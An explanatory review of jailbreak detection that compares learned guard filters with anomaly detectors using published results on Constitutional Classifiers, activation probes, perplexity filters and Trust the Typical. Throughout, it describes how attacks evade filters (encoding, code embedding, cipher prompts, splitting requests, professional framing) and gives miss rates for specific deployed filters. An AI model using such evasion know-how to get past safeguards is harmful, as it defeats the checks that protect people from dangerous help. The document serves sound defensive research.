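# Can anomaly detection catch new jailbreaks that learned filters miss?

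## What jailbreaks, learned filters and anomaly detectors are

A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation written to make a language model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. Developers defend against jailbreaks by training the model and by putting monitors around it. The usual monitor is a learned filter, also called a guard model, which is a classifier trained on labelled harmful and harmless examples. It blocks or flags whatever resembles the harmful ones. An anomaly detector models ordinary data and gives a high score to whatever departs from it. It needs no examples of attacks, so it could in principle flag an unseen attack, meaning one of a kind absent from its training data. How often it does so, and how many harmless requests it also stops, has to be measured.

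### One request and the monitors it passes

Suppose a user asks a commercial chatbot how to make a dangerous chemical and hides the question in a long role-play. A filter checks the prompt first. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes such a system from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which one classifier checked only the prompt and another checked only the response. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples it generated from written rules about what Claude should and should not help with.

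A prompt that gets through goes to the model, which splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, layer by layer, a long list of numbers called activations for each token. The model computes these anyway to answer, so a monitor that reads them can add very little computation. The simplest such monitor is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The model may also refuse at this stage because of its training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's Astra model refused 91.5% of the jailbreaks in OpenAI's own cybersecurity set, leaving about one in twelve for the other defenses to catch. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

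Another filter reads the model's response in batches as the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers got past a filter that couldn't see the prompt by having the model replace the names of chemicals with harmless words. The paper's replacement, an exchange classifier, reads the response together with the prompt. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older pair of filters, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. In the final version of the system, a probe screens the activations of every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger combination of probe and classifier. The system doesn't have to refuse a flagged request. Anthropic explained in August 2026 that when a biology classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the system sends the request to Opus 5, a model with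 less ability in biology.

The last option is to monitor traffic as a whole, which can reveal patterns across requests that no single prompt contains. OpenAI runs offline detection as well as live filters, uses context from other conversations, and has the model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk.

### The request and its wrapping

The role-play in the example can be separated from the question about the chemical. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) calls the disguising text the exploit and the harmful request the payload. Many exploits can be reused with different payloads. A website called JailbreakChat used to list exploits with a placeholder for the user's question, and visitors voted on which ones worked. Piet and colleagues call an exploit a universal jailbreak if it works with any payload. Cunningham and colleagues require only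 that it work on most of the target questions in one domain, such as chemical weapons.

Wrapping tends to make the model's answers worse, because a model that must decode a disguised question and disguise its answer has less capacity for the question itself. Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 with a graduate-level science test. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. The gap between the two worried them more than the average, since it suggested that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

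### Resemblance to harm and resemblance to ordinary use

To train a learned filter, a developer has to decide what counts as harmful and supply examples, so the filter can be no broader than the developer's idea of harm. An anomaly detector instead needs a description of ordinary use. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) collected about 40,000 harmless prompts from three public datasets and used three embedding models to turn each prompt into a point in space. Their detector, which is trained without any harmful text, measures where a new prompt falls relative to nearby harmless ones and flags outliers.

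Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, give an example in which the two designs give different results. In their training data, every function call (a request from the model to an outside program) succeeded, and those conversations were labelled safe. In a test conversation, a call failed and the assistant told the user that it had worked. The guard model had learned that function calls were safe and did not flag the conversation. The anomaly detector correctly flagged it, because the error made the conversation out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data on which the detector was built. But the detector was responding to the unfamiliar error, so it might well have flagged an honest report of the same error too.

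Computer security has faced this choice for decades. Signature detection, or misuse detection, flags only activity that matches descriptions of known attacks, whereas anomaly detection flags any activity that departs from a description of normal behaviour. In 1987, Dorothy Denning proposed the general model behind many anomaly detectors. The system keeps a profile of each user's past behaviour, compares each new audit record (a logged action) with the profile, updates the profile when necessary and reports departures. The model does not depend on a particular computer, security hole or type of intrusion, so it appealed to people worried about attacks they had not yet seen.

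The parallel with chatbots is useful but inexact. Piet and colleagues liken jailbreak detectors to antivirus software, which has to stop known attacks and may stop some new ones. However, a learned filter generalises from its examples, so it can catch variants that an exact signature would miss. Denning's anomaly detector profiled individual users, whereas *Trust The Typical* uses a single profile for everybody. Ordinary use of a general chatbot includes love poems, tax returns and malware analysis, so "normal" is much less clearly defined than it was for one clerk's logins.

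Some detectors combine elements of both designs. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) presents MTK, which records how a prompt's nearest harmless neighbours rank at each layer of a model. It then fits an outlier detector to harmless prompts only. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), who re-ran the released code in *Beyond AUROC*, point out that the ranks come from a reference bank of 1,600 prompts, half of them malicious. MTK therefore requires harmful requests, though not jailbreaks.

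### Three ways for an attack to be new

Anomaly detectors are most promising against jailbreaks that put a familiar request in a new wrapping. If the wrapping is a string of gibberish or an elaborate set of fictional rules, the prompt may look odd whatever the request is. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) applies this idea by separating a prompt's goal from its framing inside the model's activations and running anomaly detection on the framing alone. Its accuracy was similar on familiar goals and on goals absent from calibration. A wrapping that harmless users also like, such as ordinary role-play, is much harder for an anomaly detector to flag.

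A detector's success is harder to predict when the request is harmful in a new way, such as a misuse of some technology that nobody had listed when the developer trained the filter. The detector could notice the request if harmless users hardly ever raise the subject, but many dangerous subjects are part of someone's job. In a July 2026 post on the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists penetration testing and exploit development among activities that security professionals carry out every day and that attackers also want help with. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation, but the wording of a request is seldom enough to determine either.

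Some jailbreaks are harmful requests in ordinary language, such as a fluent question on a common subject, perhaps with a plausible professional excuse. An anomaly detector that reads only the prompt cannot catch these, even in principle, because nothing in the prompt is unusual. Some definitions leave them out. Anthropic describes jailbreaks as "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards". Yet three of the twelve families of jailbreak that Tehabsim and colleagues include simply paraphrase a harmful request persuasively, which is still natural language. Ganguly and colleagues therefore go too far in holding that adversarial prompts are out-of-distribution by definition because they must deviate from natural language. An ordinary prompt can still draw an unusual response, which Feng and colleagues test separately from unusual prompts, and a run of ordinary prompts from one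 account may look unusual as a group.

### Measuring a detector

Most detectors give each request a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a request is flagged. The table shows 1,000 invented requests, 100 of them attacks and 900 harmless, sorted by an imaginary detector's score. The last three columns show the results of flagging every request in that row and the rows above it.

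| Score | Attacks | Harmless requests | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 100 | 60 | 9 | 60% | 1% | 87% |
| 70 to 89 | 20 | 36 | 80% | 5% | 64% |
| 30 to 69 | 15 | 315 | 95% | 40% | 21% |
| 0 to 29 | 5 | 540 | 100% | 100% | 10% |

Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags. With the threshold at 70, it flags 80 of the 100 attacks, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are attacks, here 80 of 125, or 64%. Precision depends on the mix of traffic, and it drops steeply when attacks are much rarer than in this table, where they make up one in ten requests.

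Two further measures help compare detectors whose operators might choose different thresholds. The false-positive rate at 95% recall is the share of harmless requests flagged when the threshold is just low enough to catch 95% of attacks. In the table, that threshold is 30 and the rate is 40%. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless request, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table contains 90,000 pairs of one attack and one harmless request. The attack scores higher in about 83,000 of them, counting ties within a row as half, which gives an AUROC of 0.92.

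A detector with an AUROC of 0.92 can still block two in five harmless requests when it is set to catch 95% of attacks. Ganguly and colleagues tested several filters on OR-Bench, a benchmark built around harmless requests that look harmful. Of two learned filters they tested, DuoGuard had the higher AUROC, 0.931 compared with 0.891 for Llama Guard 3. But at 95% recall, DuoGuard's false-positive rate was 43.5%, about three times Llama Guard 3's 14.8%.

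Their own anomaly detector varied widely on the same measure. The better of its two versions flagged 16% of harmless prompts when set to catch 95% of the harmful ones in AdvBench, and 59% when set to catch the same share in MaliciousInstruct. Both datasets are collections of harmful requests in plain words. If such requests were out-of-distribution by definition, the 59% figure should have been far lower.

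A detector with the same AUROC can also fail in the opposite way, catching almost no attacks at a strict threshold. Suppose that all 100 attacks scored above 828 of the harmless requests and below the other 72. The AUROC would again be 0.92, since 828 is 92% of 900. But a threshold that allowed 5% false positives would flag the top 45 harmless requests and no attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues found nearly this result when they ran MTK on Llama-3, an open model from Meta. Against one family of attacks, which adds a suffix to a harmful request, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 but a recall of 0.2% at the threshold meant to allow 5% false positives. On the older Llama-2, recall for the same family rose from 11% to 100% as the false-positive rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%. With the threshold set for 1% false positives, none of the four detectors they tested that read a model's internals averaged more than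 41.6% recall across the twelve families, although average AUROC reached 0.962.

A false-positive rate also depends on the harmless text used to measure it. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold to give a 5% false-positive rate on curated instructions. With that threshold, MTK flagged between 12% and 27% of prompts from real users, depending on the model.

Whether a detector's false-positive rate is too high depends on what happens to the requests it flags. Cunningham and colleagues say that a refusal rate of 0.38% on live traffic limited the first Constitutional Classifiers' practicality as a product. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the successor refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A detector that blocked requests by itself at a 5% false-positive rate would refuse a hundred times as many. The same detector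 might be acceptable as a first screen. In an earlier two-stage version of Anthropic's system, about 10% of traffic went on to the second classifier, and most of those users would not have noticed.

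## How learned filters fail on attacks absent from their training

A learned filter learns only from the examples its developer supplies. It also scores prompts unlike any of those examples, but training hasn't corrected it on such prompts, so the scores may be wrong. In published tests, filters lose between none and nearly all of their recall on these prompts, depending on the filter and the attack.

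### Why training leaves gaps

A simple filter applies the arithmetic of a linear probe to numerical features of a text, x₁, x₂ and so on, with a constant b added:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The probability of harm is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss on a training example is −log p if the example is harmful and −log(1 − p) if it is harmless, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. Training changes the weights to reduce the total loss. Each example moves the weight wⱼ by an amount proportional to (y − p)xⱼ, where y is 1 for a harmful example and 0 for a harmless one.

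If a feature is zero in every training example, training never changes its weight. In an invented example, x₁ counts openly harmful phrases, x₂ is 1 for encoded text and 0 otherwise, and the training data contain no encoded text. Training ends with w₁ = 2 and b = −3, while w₂ keeps its starting value of 0. A plain request with three harmful phrases gets z = 3, a 95% probability of harm. Encoding the request hides the phrases, so z falls to −3 and the probability to 5%. If w₂ had started at 7, the filter would have had the same training loss but would have flagged all encoded text, harmless or not.

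Real guard models are usually language models that developers have trained further on labelled examples. They learned their features earlier, from a huge range of text, so a disguised request may share features with the plain one, and the filter may catch it without having been trained on such an example. Whether it does depends on the design. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained several probes on the same data to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Two of the designs missed similar shares of short attacks, 10.0% and 8.6%. When the attack sat inside a very long prompt, a kind absent from training, the first design missed 87.9% and the second 3.0%. The first averages evidence over the whole prompt, which dilutes a short attack. The second averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. The researchers, at Google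 DeepMind, could design for long prompts because they knew these were coming, but developers have no such warning of a disguise that nobody has invented.

### The same requests in three disguises

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, tested how much the wording of a request affects LlamaGuard-8B, a guard model from Meta's Llama Guard family. They took 100 unsafe prompts in plain language from a public dataset and rewrote each with three published methods, producing 300 jailbreaks. One method wraps the request in a scripted template, another embeds it in program code, and the third encodes its characters.

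The filter flagged 72% of the plain prompts, 50% of the templates, 20% of the prompts in code and 12% of the encoded ones. With 100 prompts in each group, sampling error is at most about ten percentage points either way, so it cannot explain the fall from 72% to 12%. Disguise doesn't explain every miss, because the filter also missed 28 of the 100 requests in plain language.

Each result covers one method, and other methods of the same type could do better or worse. The test also contained no harmless code or harmless encoded text, so a filter that flagged everything encoded would have scored 100% on that group. In addition, the test covered only the filter. The chatbot might have been unable to decode some of the disguised prompts, which would make them useless as jailbreaks. The test does show that a filter can recognise a request in one form and miss it in another. All three disguises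 look unusual, which makes them promising targets for an anomaly detector.

### Familiar prompts and new ones

A larger comparison used prompts that look much more ordinary. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Most of the new prompts present a harmful request as professional work, such as research or a corporate security check. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate model on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy was only 33.8% on the new ones. Young suspects that developers trained some of the filters on the public prompts or similar ones, but accepts that the results cannot prove it.

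Accuracy exaggerates the problem because the public set has a larger share of harmless prompts, about 500 of 1,300, compared with 10 of 145 in the new set. A filter that flagged nothing would be 38% accurate on the public set and 7% accurate on the new one. Young also reports each filter's accuracy on all harmful prompts and on all harmless prompts, which is enough to estimate recall on each set. In the table, the lower estimate of recall on new prompts assumes that the filter passed all ten harmless ones, and the higher estimate assumes that it passed none.

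| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29% to 36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37% to 44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | about 82% | 43% to 50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | about 33% | 24% to 32% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46% to 53% |
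| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19% to 27% |

The three strongest filters lost between about two-fifths and two-thirds of their recall on new prompts. LlamaGuard-3-8B lost 26 points of accuracy, but its recall hardly changed, as it caught about one in five harmful prompts whether they were old or new.

Young suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B might be a better choice than Qwen3Guard-8B where new attacks are likely, because its accuracy fell least. That seems a poor reason to choose it, since it classified only 49.9% of harmful prompts and 65.7% of harmless ones correctly, which is not much better than chance. In 11.1% of cases it gave no verdict and answered the prompt as a chatbot would, sometimes supplying the harmful content. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of cases. Young says this happens because both models began as general assistants and some prompts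 bring back that behaviour.

The new prompts are also harder for reasons that have little to do with novelty. In one, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to get into the vendor database, whereas a typical public prompt asks outright for malware. Young acknowledges that the new set may be biased towards styles of attack expected to succeed, and gives a margin of error of 8.2 percentage points for it. The filters did worst on 28 prompts with a corporate framing, and even the best filter caught only a quarter of these. Because these prompts resemble office email, an anomaly detector that reads only the text would probably miss many of them too.

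### Unseen attacks that filters do catch

Filters sometimes handle unseen attacks very well. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on two sets of jailbreaks that they had not used in training. For the first, they applied known jailbreaks, such as adding a suffix, to plain requests for help with cyberattacks. For the second, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each request as part of a narrative, and checked that the model's response to the rewritten request was harmful.

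The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further work missed 2.4% of the known jailbreaks. It missed 8.6% of the plain requests, so the disguises seem to have made the requests easier to catch. But it missed 42.5% of the narratives. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model acting as the filter, missed 8.7% and 20.7% respectively. Another probe missed only 3.9% of the narratives, but it also flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. The researchers conclude that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense.

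*AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports an even smaller loss for a defense that selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads, the components that control how tokens influence one another. Trained on plain harmful prompts alone, the defense rejected 96.4% of attacks on average. Adding human-written and machine-optimised jailbreaks to the training data raised this only to 96.6%. The over-refusal rate was about 10% in both cases. This defense works inside the protected model, which may already have computed what a disguised request means, so the result doesn't directly apply to a separate filter that reads only text.

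Testing a filter against only one kind of attack can also make it look much safer than it is. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested two kinds of attack on an 8-billion-parameter guard model. A genetic search, which repeatedly varies and selects prompts, got past the model in 3% of attempts, after trying a median of 720 candidates per request. Attacks written by a language model got past it in 19% of attempts, with a median of 24 candidates.

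### Training on attacks that nobody has used yet

Developers can respond by making the training data broader than any collection of past attacks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, is the fullest published attempt. It uses a written set of rules, called a constitution, that lists categories of permitted and forbidden content. For example, the rules permit explaining the properties of household chemicals but forbid explaining how to purify restricted ones. The training data therefore includes examples close to the intended boundary on both sides.

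A language model without safety training wrote requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless responses. The researchers multiplied these examples by translating and paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, sometimes several at once. They also had a language model generate new attacks from descriptions of known techniques. The response filter estimates after every token whether the complete response will be harmful, so it can stop a response partway through.

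In the Anthropic experiment, recall at a fixed false-positive rate generally rose as the researchers added training data and transformed it in more ways. Larger filters also did better, and for prompts they had a smaller gap between familiar and held-out attacks. In two families of guard models, however, Young found that the smaller version was more accurate. The Anthropic experiment is the better test of size because it held the amount of training data and the training settings fixed.

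The best-known results come from two different systems. Anthropic first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it, about 183 of whom actively participated. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitted 113 reports, but none got answers to all ten questions. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so the result is weak evidence about how well a filter that people could use would work.

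The second system covered only chemical weapons, and Anthropic tested it automatically. The test included 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques and transformations absent from the training data. The model blocked more than 95% of these attempts with the filters and 14% without them. The filters added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on ordinary traffic and 23.7% to the cost of running the model. When the researchers applied the improved method to the wider set of weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%.

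Blocking 95% of held-out attacks is strong evidence that synthetic training generalises beyond its own examples. It is weaker evidence about attacks from outside, because the same researchers built both the training and test attacks and set the thresholds to maximise recall on their own jailbreak dataset. A bug bounty found one universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's later summary.

People attacking the first generation also split harmful requests into harmless-looking pieces and had the model put them together, which the synthetic data had not covered well enough. Cunningham and colleagues responded partly by changing what the filter reads, with an exchange classifier that compares a response with its prompt. They also found that a probe on activations and a text classifier made less similar errors than two text classifiers did, although all were trained on the same kind of data. Together,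 the probe and the text classifier caught more attacks than either did alone.

The final version of that system required about 1% extra computation, far less than the first generation. It faced about 198,000 attack queries over an estimated 1,736 hours. Testers found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions, and no jailbreak that drew such answers to all eight. Cunningham and colleagues report this as their lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but the counts are too small to rank the systems confidently. At the first generation's rate, testers would find about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, and would find one or none by chance about one time in nine. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the bounty program had found universal jailbreaks for an earlier two-stage version,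 using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### Production filters in 2026

Later tests were less favourable. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that one attack evaded Anthropic's latest deployed biology classifier on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful prompts, across three Claude models. Twenty-five prompts are too few for a precise rate, but enough to show that broad synthetic training left at least one serious weakness. The attack reduced the models' abilities by less than 5%, which undercuts the hope that an effective disguise must make a model's answers much worse.

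Anthropic encountered a smaller gap in its filters in June 2026, within days of releasing Claude Fable 5. Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users until July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the behaviour as borderline because every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Learned filters usually improve this way after a miss. Anthropic already knew about the technique when it trained the new classifier, so the 99% figure doesn't measure recall on new techniques.

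Anthropic also leaves what it calls a safety margin, blocking many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards blocked almost all biology requests. Anthropic then rewrote the rules with more detailed exceptions and retrained the classifier, and by August it had cut biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. A wide margin catches unseen attacks that score close to the boundary, but not those that the filter scores as clearly harmless, like the encoded request with a 5% probability in the invented example.

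Anthropic relies on identity checks for users with a legitimate need for the blocked subjects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes two versions of one model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos.

Outsiders can do little to measure how well any of these production filters work. Young excluded commercial filters because their terms of service restrict adversarial testing. Google has put probes based on the DeepMind research into Gemini, but the published miss rates come from test sets, and attackers in live traffic may use a very different mix of techniques. Even a public failure can be hard to classify. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after launch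 and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since drafted a five-level severity scale whose lowest level covers techniques that give attackers nothing beyond their existing tools.

Developers lack some of this information too. They can count the requests that a filter refuses and have people check a sample for mistakes. But an attack that passes every monitor is not counted, so a low refusal rate in live traffic can occur with either high or very low recall.

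## Detecting anomalies in the text of prompts and responses

Anomaly detectors that use only text can run outside the model, so an operator doesn't need access to the model's activations. The oldest detectors of this kind measure how predictable a prompt is. Later ones compare a prompt's meaning with that of ordinary prompts, and some also examine the response.

### Perplexity

A language model reads a text one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity combines the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ that the model assigned to the n tokens that actually came next:

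perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)/n)

Suppose a text has four tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, so the text's perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. A text in which every token had a probability of 1 in 2.8 would have the same perplexity.

A perplexity filter flags any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. The best-known automated attack of 2023 adds a suffix to a harmful request and keeps changing the suffix's tokens until the model complies. The suffix usually ends up as gibberish, which gives it high perplexity. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the filter against this attack in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023). They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request without a suffix, and the filter caught nearly every suffix attack on five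 open models. It also flagged about 6% of harmless instructions, and a version that checked ten tokens at a time flagged about 9%. Jain and colleagues thought this was too many to refuse, but suggested that a system could apply other defenses to the flagged prompts.

Checking ten tokens at a time makes short anomalies easier to spot, because an average over the whole prompt dilutes them. If 99 tokens have a probability of 1 in 4 and one token has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the odd token raises the prompt's perplexity only from 4 to about 4.3, but it raises the perplexity of a ten-token window to 8.7. Dilution gets worse as prompts get longer. Twenty tokens of gibberish, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, would give a 100-token prompt a perplexity of 19 but a 1,000-token prompt a perplexity of only 4.7. A window entirely within the gibberish has a perplexity of 10,000 in both prompts.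 However, a long harmless prompt has many windows, any of which might contain something surprising.

Harmless text is often surprising to a language model too. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web addresses and mathematics can have high perplexity and cause false alarms. The paper studies a related attack, in which someone hides instructions in an email that the model will read. Perplexity detected gibberish instructions extremely well but readable ones poorly.

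Perplexity filters can miss fluent jailbreaks. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, collected 100 of them, such as role-plays and hypothetical scenarios, and their perplexity filter flagged none at any of five thresholds. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, used perplexity as a baseline and found an AUROC of about 0.5, or chance, on one group of hand-written jailbreaks and about 0.68 on another.

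Perplexity did far worse than chance on an attack in which the user and the model communicate in cipher. Its AUROC was below 0.03, so the enciphered prompts were almost always more predictable than the harmless ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the attack's fixed format and worked examples. A filter that also flagged unusually predictable text would catch this attack, but it would flag forms, lists and other repetitive text that people paste into chatbots.

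Encoded text often has few characters per token, because tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, usually keep common words whole and break unfamiliar strings into small pieces. *Broken-Token* (2025) detects it by counting the characters per token, which doesn't require running a language model. Perplexity can also supplement a learned filter, and Feng and colleagues combine it with a guard model.

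### How Trust the Typical scores a prompt

A fluent request for a dangerous recipe may have the same perplexity as a request for soup. Trust the Typical, or T3, which Ganguly and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, looks for unusual meaning instead. It compares a batch of new prompts with a reference set of safe ones. Three text encoders turn every prompt into a point in space, with similar meanings close together. Around each point, T3 draws a ball just large enough to contain the point's k nearest neighbours from its own set. It then computes four measures for each new prompt:

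- Precision is 1 if the new prompt lies inside the ball of at least one reference prompt, and 0 otherwise.
- Density is the number of reference balls that contain the new prompt, divided by a constant.
- Recall is the share of reference prompts that lie inside the new prompt's own ball.
- Coverage is 1 if at least one reference prompt lies inside the new prompt's own ball, and 0 otherwise.

All four names here describe the position of a single prompt, though two of them usually describe a detector's accuracy. T3 computes the four measures with each of three encoders, so each prompt gets twelve numbers. It then fits a density model to the numbers for safe prompts only. One version uses a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as a sum of bell-shaped clusters, and the other uses a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around most of the data. A new prompt scores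 high if its twelve numbers would be unlikely for a safe prompt, and T3 flags it if the score exceeds a threshold.

Ganguly and colleagues say that none of the safe prompts in their main tests were harmful or toxic. They list three sources for these prompts in the body of the paper, but the appendix adds a fourth, Anthropic's hh-rlhf, and they say its "safe" examples contain a lot of toxic content. The reference set may therefore be less clean than they intended.

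Precision and density depend only on the new prompt and the reference set. Recall and coverage also depend on the other prompts in the batch, because their distance from the new prompt determines the size of its ball. Suppose k is 5, with 1,000 reference prompts and 1,000 new ones. If 100 of the new prompts are attacks in the same style, each attack has at least five others close by. Its ball is therefore small and probably contains no reference prompts, in which case its recall and coverage are zero.

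When a single attack is instead mixed with 999 harmless prompts, its ball must grow until it reaches five of them. Since the harmless prompts come from the same population as the reference prompts, the ball will by then also contain about five reference prompts, as it would for an ordinary prompt. Recall and coverage therefore provide no information about the attack, however strange it is.

The two batch-dependent measures account for much of T3's published accuracy. Ganguly and colleagues ran T3 on four test sets with different combinations of measures. Precision and density alone scored 21% to 35% on their main error metric, while all four measures together scored 0.1% to 1.6%. A benchmark with hundreds of similar harmful prompts is therefore a favourable test for T3. In live traffic, where attacks may be rare and unlike one another, its accuracy may be closer to that of precision and density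 alone.

### What T3 caught

Ganguly and colleagues define their main error measure, FPR@95, as the false-positive rate at 95% recall. However, some published values do not fit this definition. Their OR-Bench test has 1,500 harmless prompts and 600 harmful ones. The learned filter DuoGuard's value of 43.5% would be 652.5 of the harmless prompts, which is impossible, but it is exactly 261 of the harmful ones. In another test, T3's value of 4.35% would be 10.9 of 250 harmless prompts, but it matches 2 of 46 harmful ones.

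The FPR@95 values are probably the share of harmful prompts that a detector misses when it flags 5% of harmless ones. Research on out-of-distribution detection often uses the term this way, because it treats ordinary data as the class to be recognised. A low value is good under either definition, but the two values can differ greatly for the same detector.

The table gives the values as published. For each test set, it compares PolyGuard, a learned filter, with whichever version of T3 had the lower FPR@95.

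| Test set | T3 FPR@95 | PolyGuard FPR@95 | T3 AUROC | PolyGuard AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 2.0% | 53.2% | 0.994 | 0.783 |
| AdvBench | 15.8% | 66.5% | 0.968 | 0.867 |
| OR-Bench | 22.2% | 53.2% | 0.911 | 0.872 |
| JailbreakBench | 45.4% | 72.0% | 0.862 | 0.790 |
| HarmBench | 58.5% | 64.5% | 0.810 | 0.860 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 59.0% | 78.0% | 0.828 | 0.850 |
| BeaverTails | 78.5% | 72.7% | 0.728 | 0.807 |
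| XSTest | 81.4% | 87.1% | 0.679 | 0.801 |

If the values are shares of harmful prompts missed, T3 caught 98% of OffensEval, 84% of AdvBench, 42% of HarmBench and 19% of XSTest while flagging 5% of safe prompts. If they are false-positive rates, T3 would have to flag four in five safe prompts to catch 95% of the harmful ones in XSTest. Under either definition, T3 would be too unreliable to use alone on XSTest.

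T3 has a lower FPR@95 than PolyGuard on every set except BeaverTails, but PolyGuard has the higher AUROC on the last four. Ganguly and colleagues' claim that T3 is substantially more robust than existing methods against jailbreaks therefore holds on only some of these sets. PolyGuard was also at a disadvantage, because it normally reads a prompt with its response and they paired every prompt with the same invented refusal.

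### Are attacks atypical?

Ganguly and colleagues compared T3 with simpler detectors, and the results give reason to doubt the premise behind T3 that harmful prompts are unusual. One detector used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a prompt lies from the average safe prompt, scaled by how much safe prompts vary in each direction. Its AUROC was 0.27 on AdvBench and 0.23 on XSTest. The AdvBench result means that a random safe prompt lay farther from the average than a random AdvBench prompt about 73% of the time.

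Harmful requests may lie closer to the middle because AdvBench requests are short instructions, much like many of the safe ones, while the safe set covers a wide range of subjects and styles. T3 still reached 0.968 on AdvBench, perhaps because the requests there resemble one another and T3's batch-dependent measures detect such clusters. If so, T3 might miss the same request when it arrives alone.

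The test sets also contain fewer jailbreaks than one might expect. OffensEval consists of offensive social media posts. HarmBench, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct consist mostly of plain harmful requests, which researchers turn into jailbreaks. Jain and colleagues, for example, had to add suffixes to AdvBench requests to attack their models. XSTest contrasts harmful prompts with harmless ones that sound similar, so T3's poor result there is unsurprising. JailbreakBench provides both plain and disguised requests, but Ganguly and colleagues do not specify which they used.

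Many of these results therefore measure whether T3 can detect a harmful subject or an offensive tone, which a learned filter can already do. Only two of T3's tests clearly focus on disguise.

One of these tests used 46 prompts from HILL, a method that turns harmful instructions into innocent-looking questions from a student. T3's AUROC was 0.98, and its FPR@95 of 4.35% probably means that it missed two of the 46. This is encouraging because the questions are fluent and imitate a common use of chatbots. However, T3 may have picked up on HILL's style, since all 46 prompts came from that method and the safe prompts came from Dolly, a general collection of instructions. Testing T3 on harmless questions from real students would have shown whether it could distinguish them from HILL's prompts.

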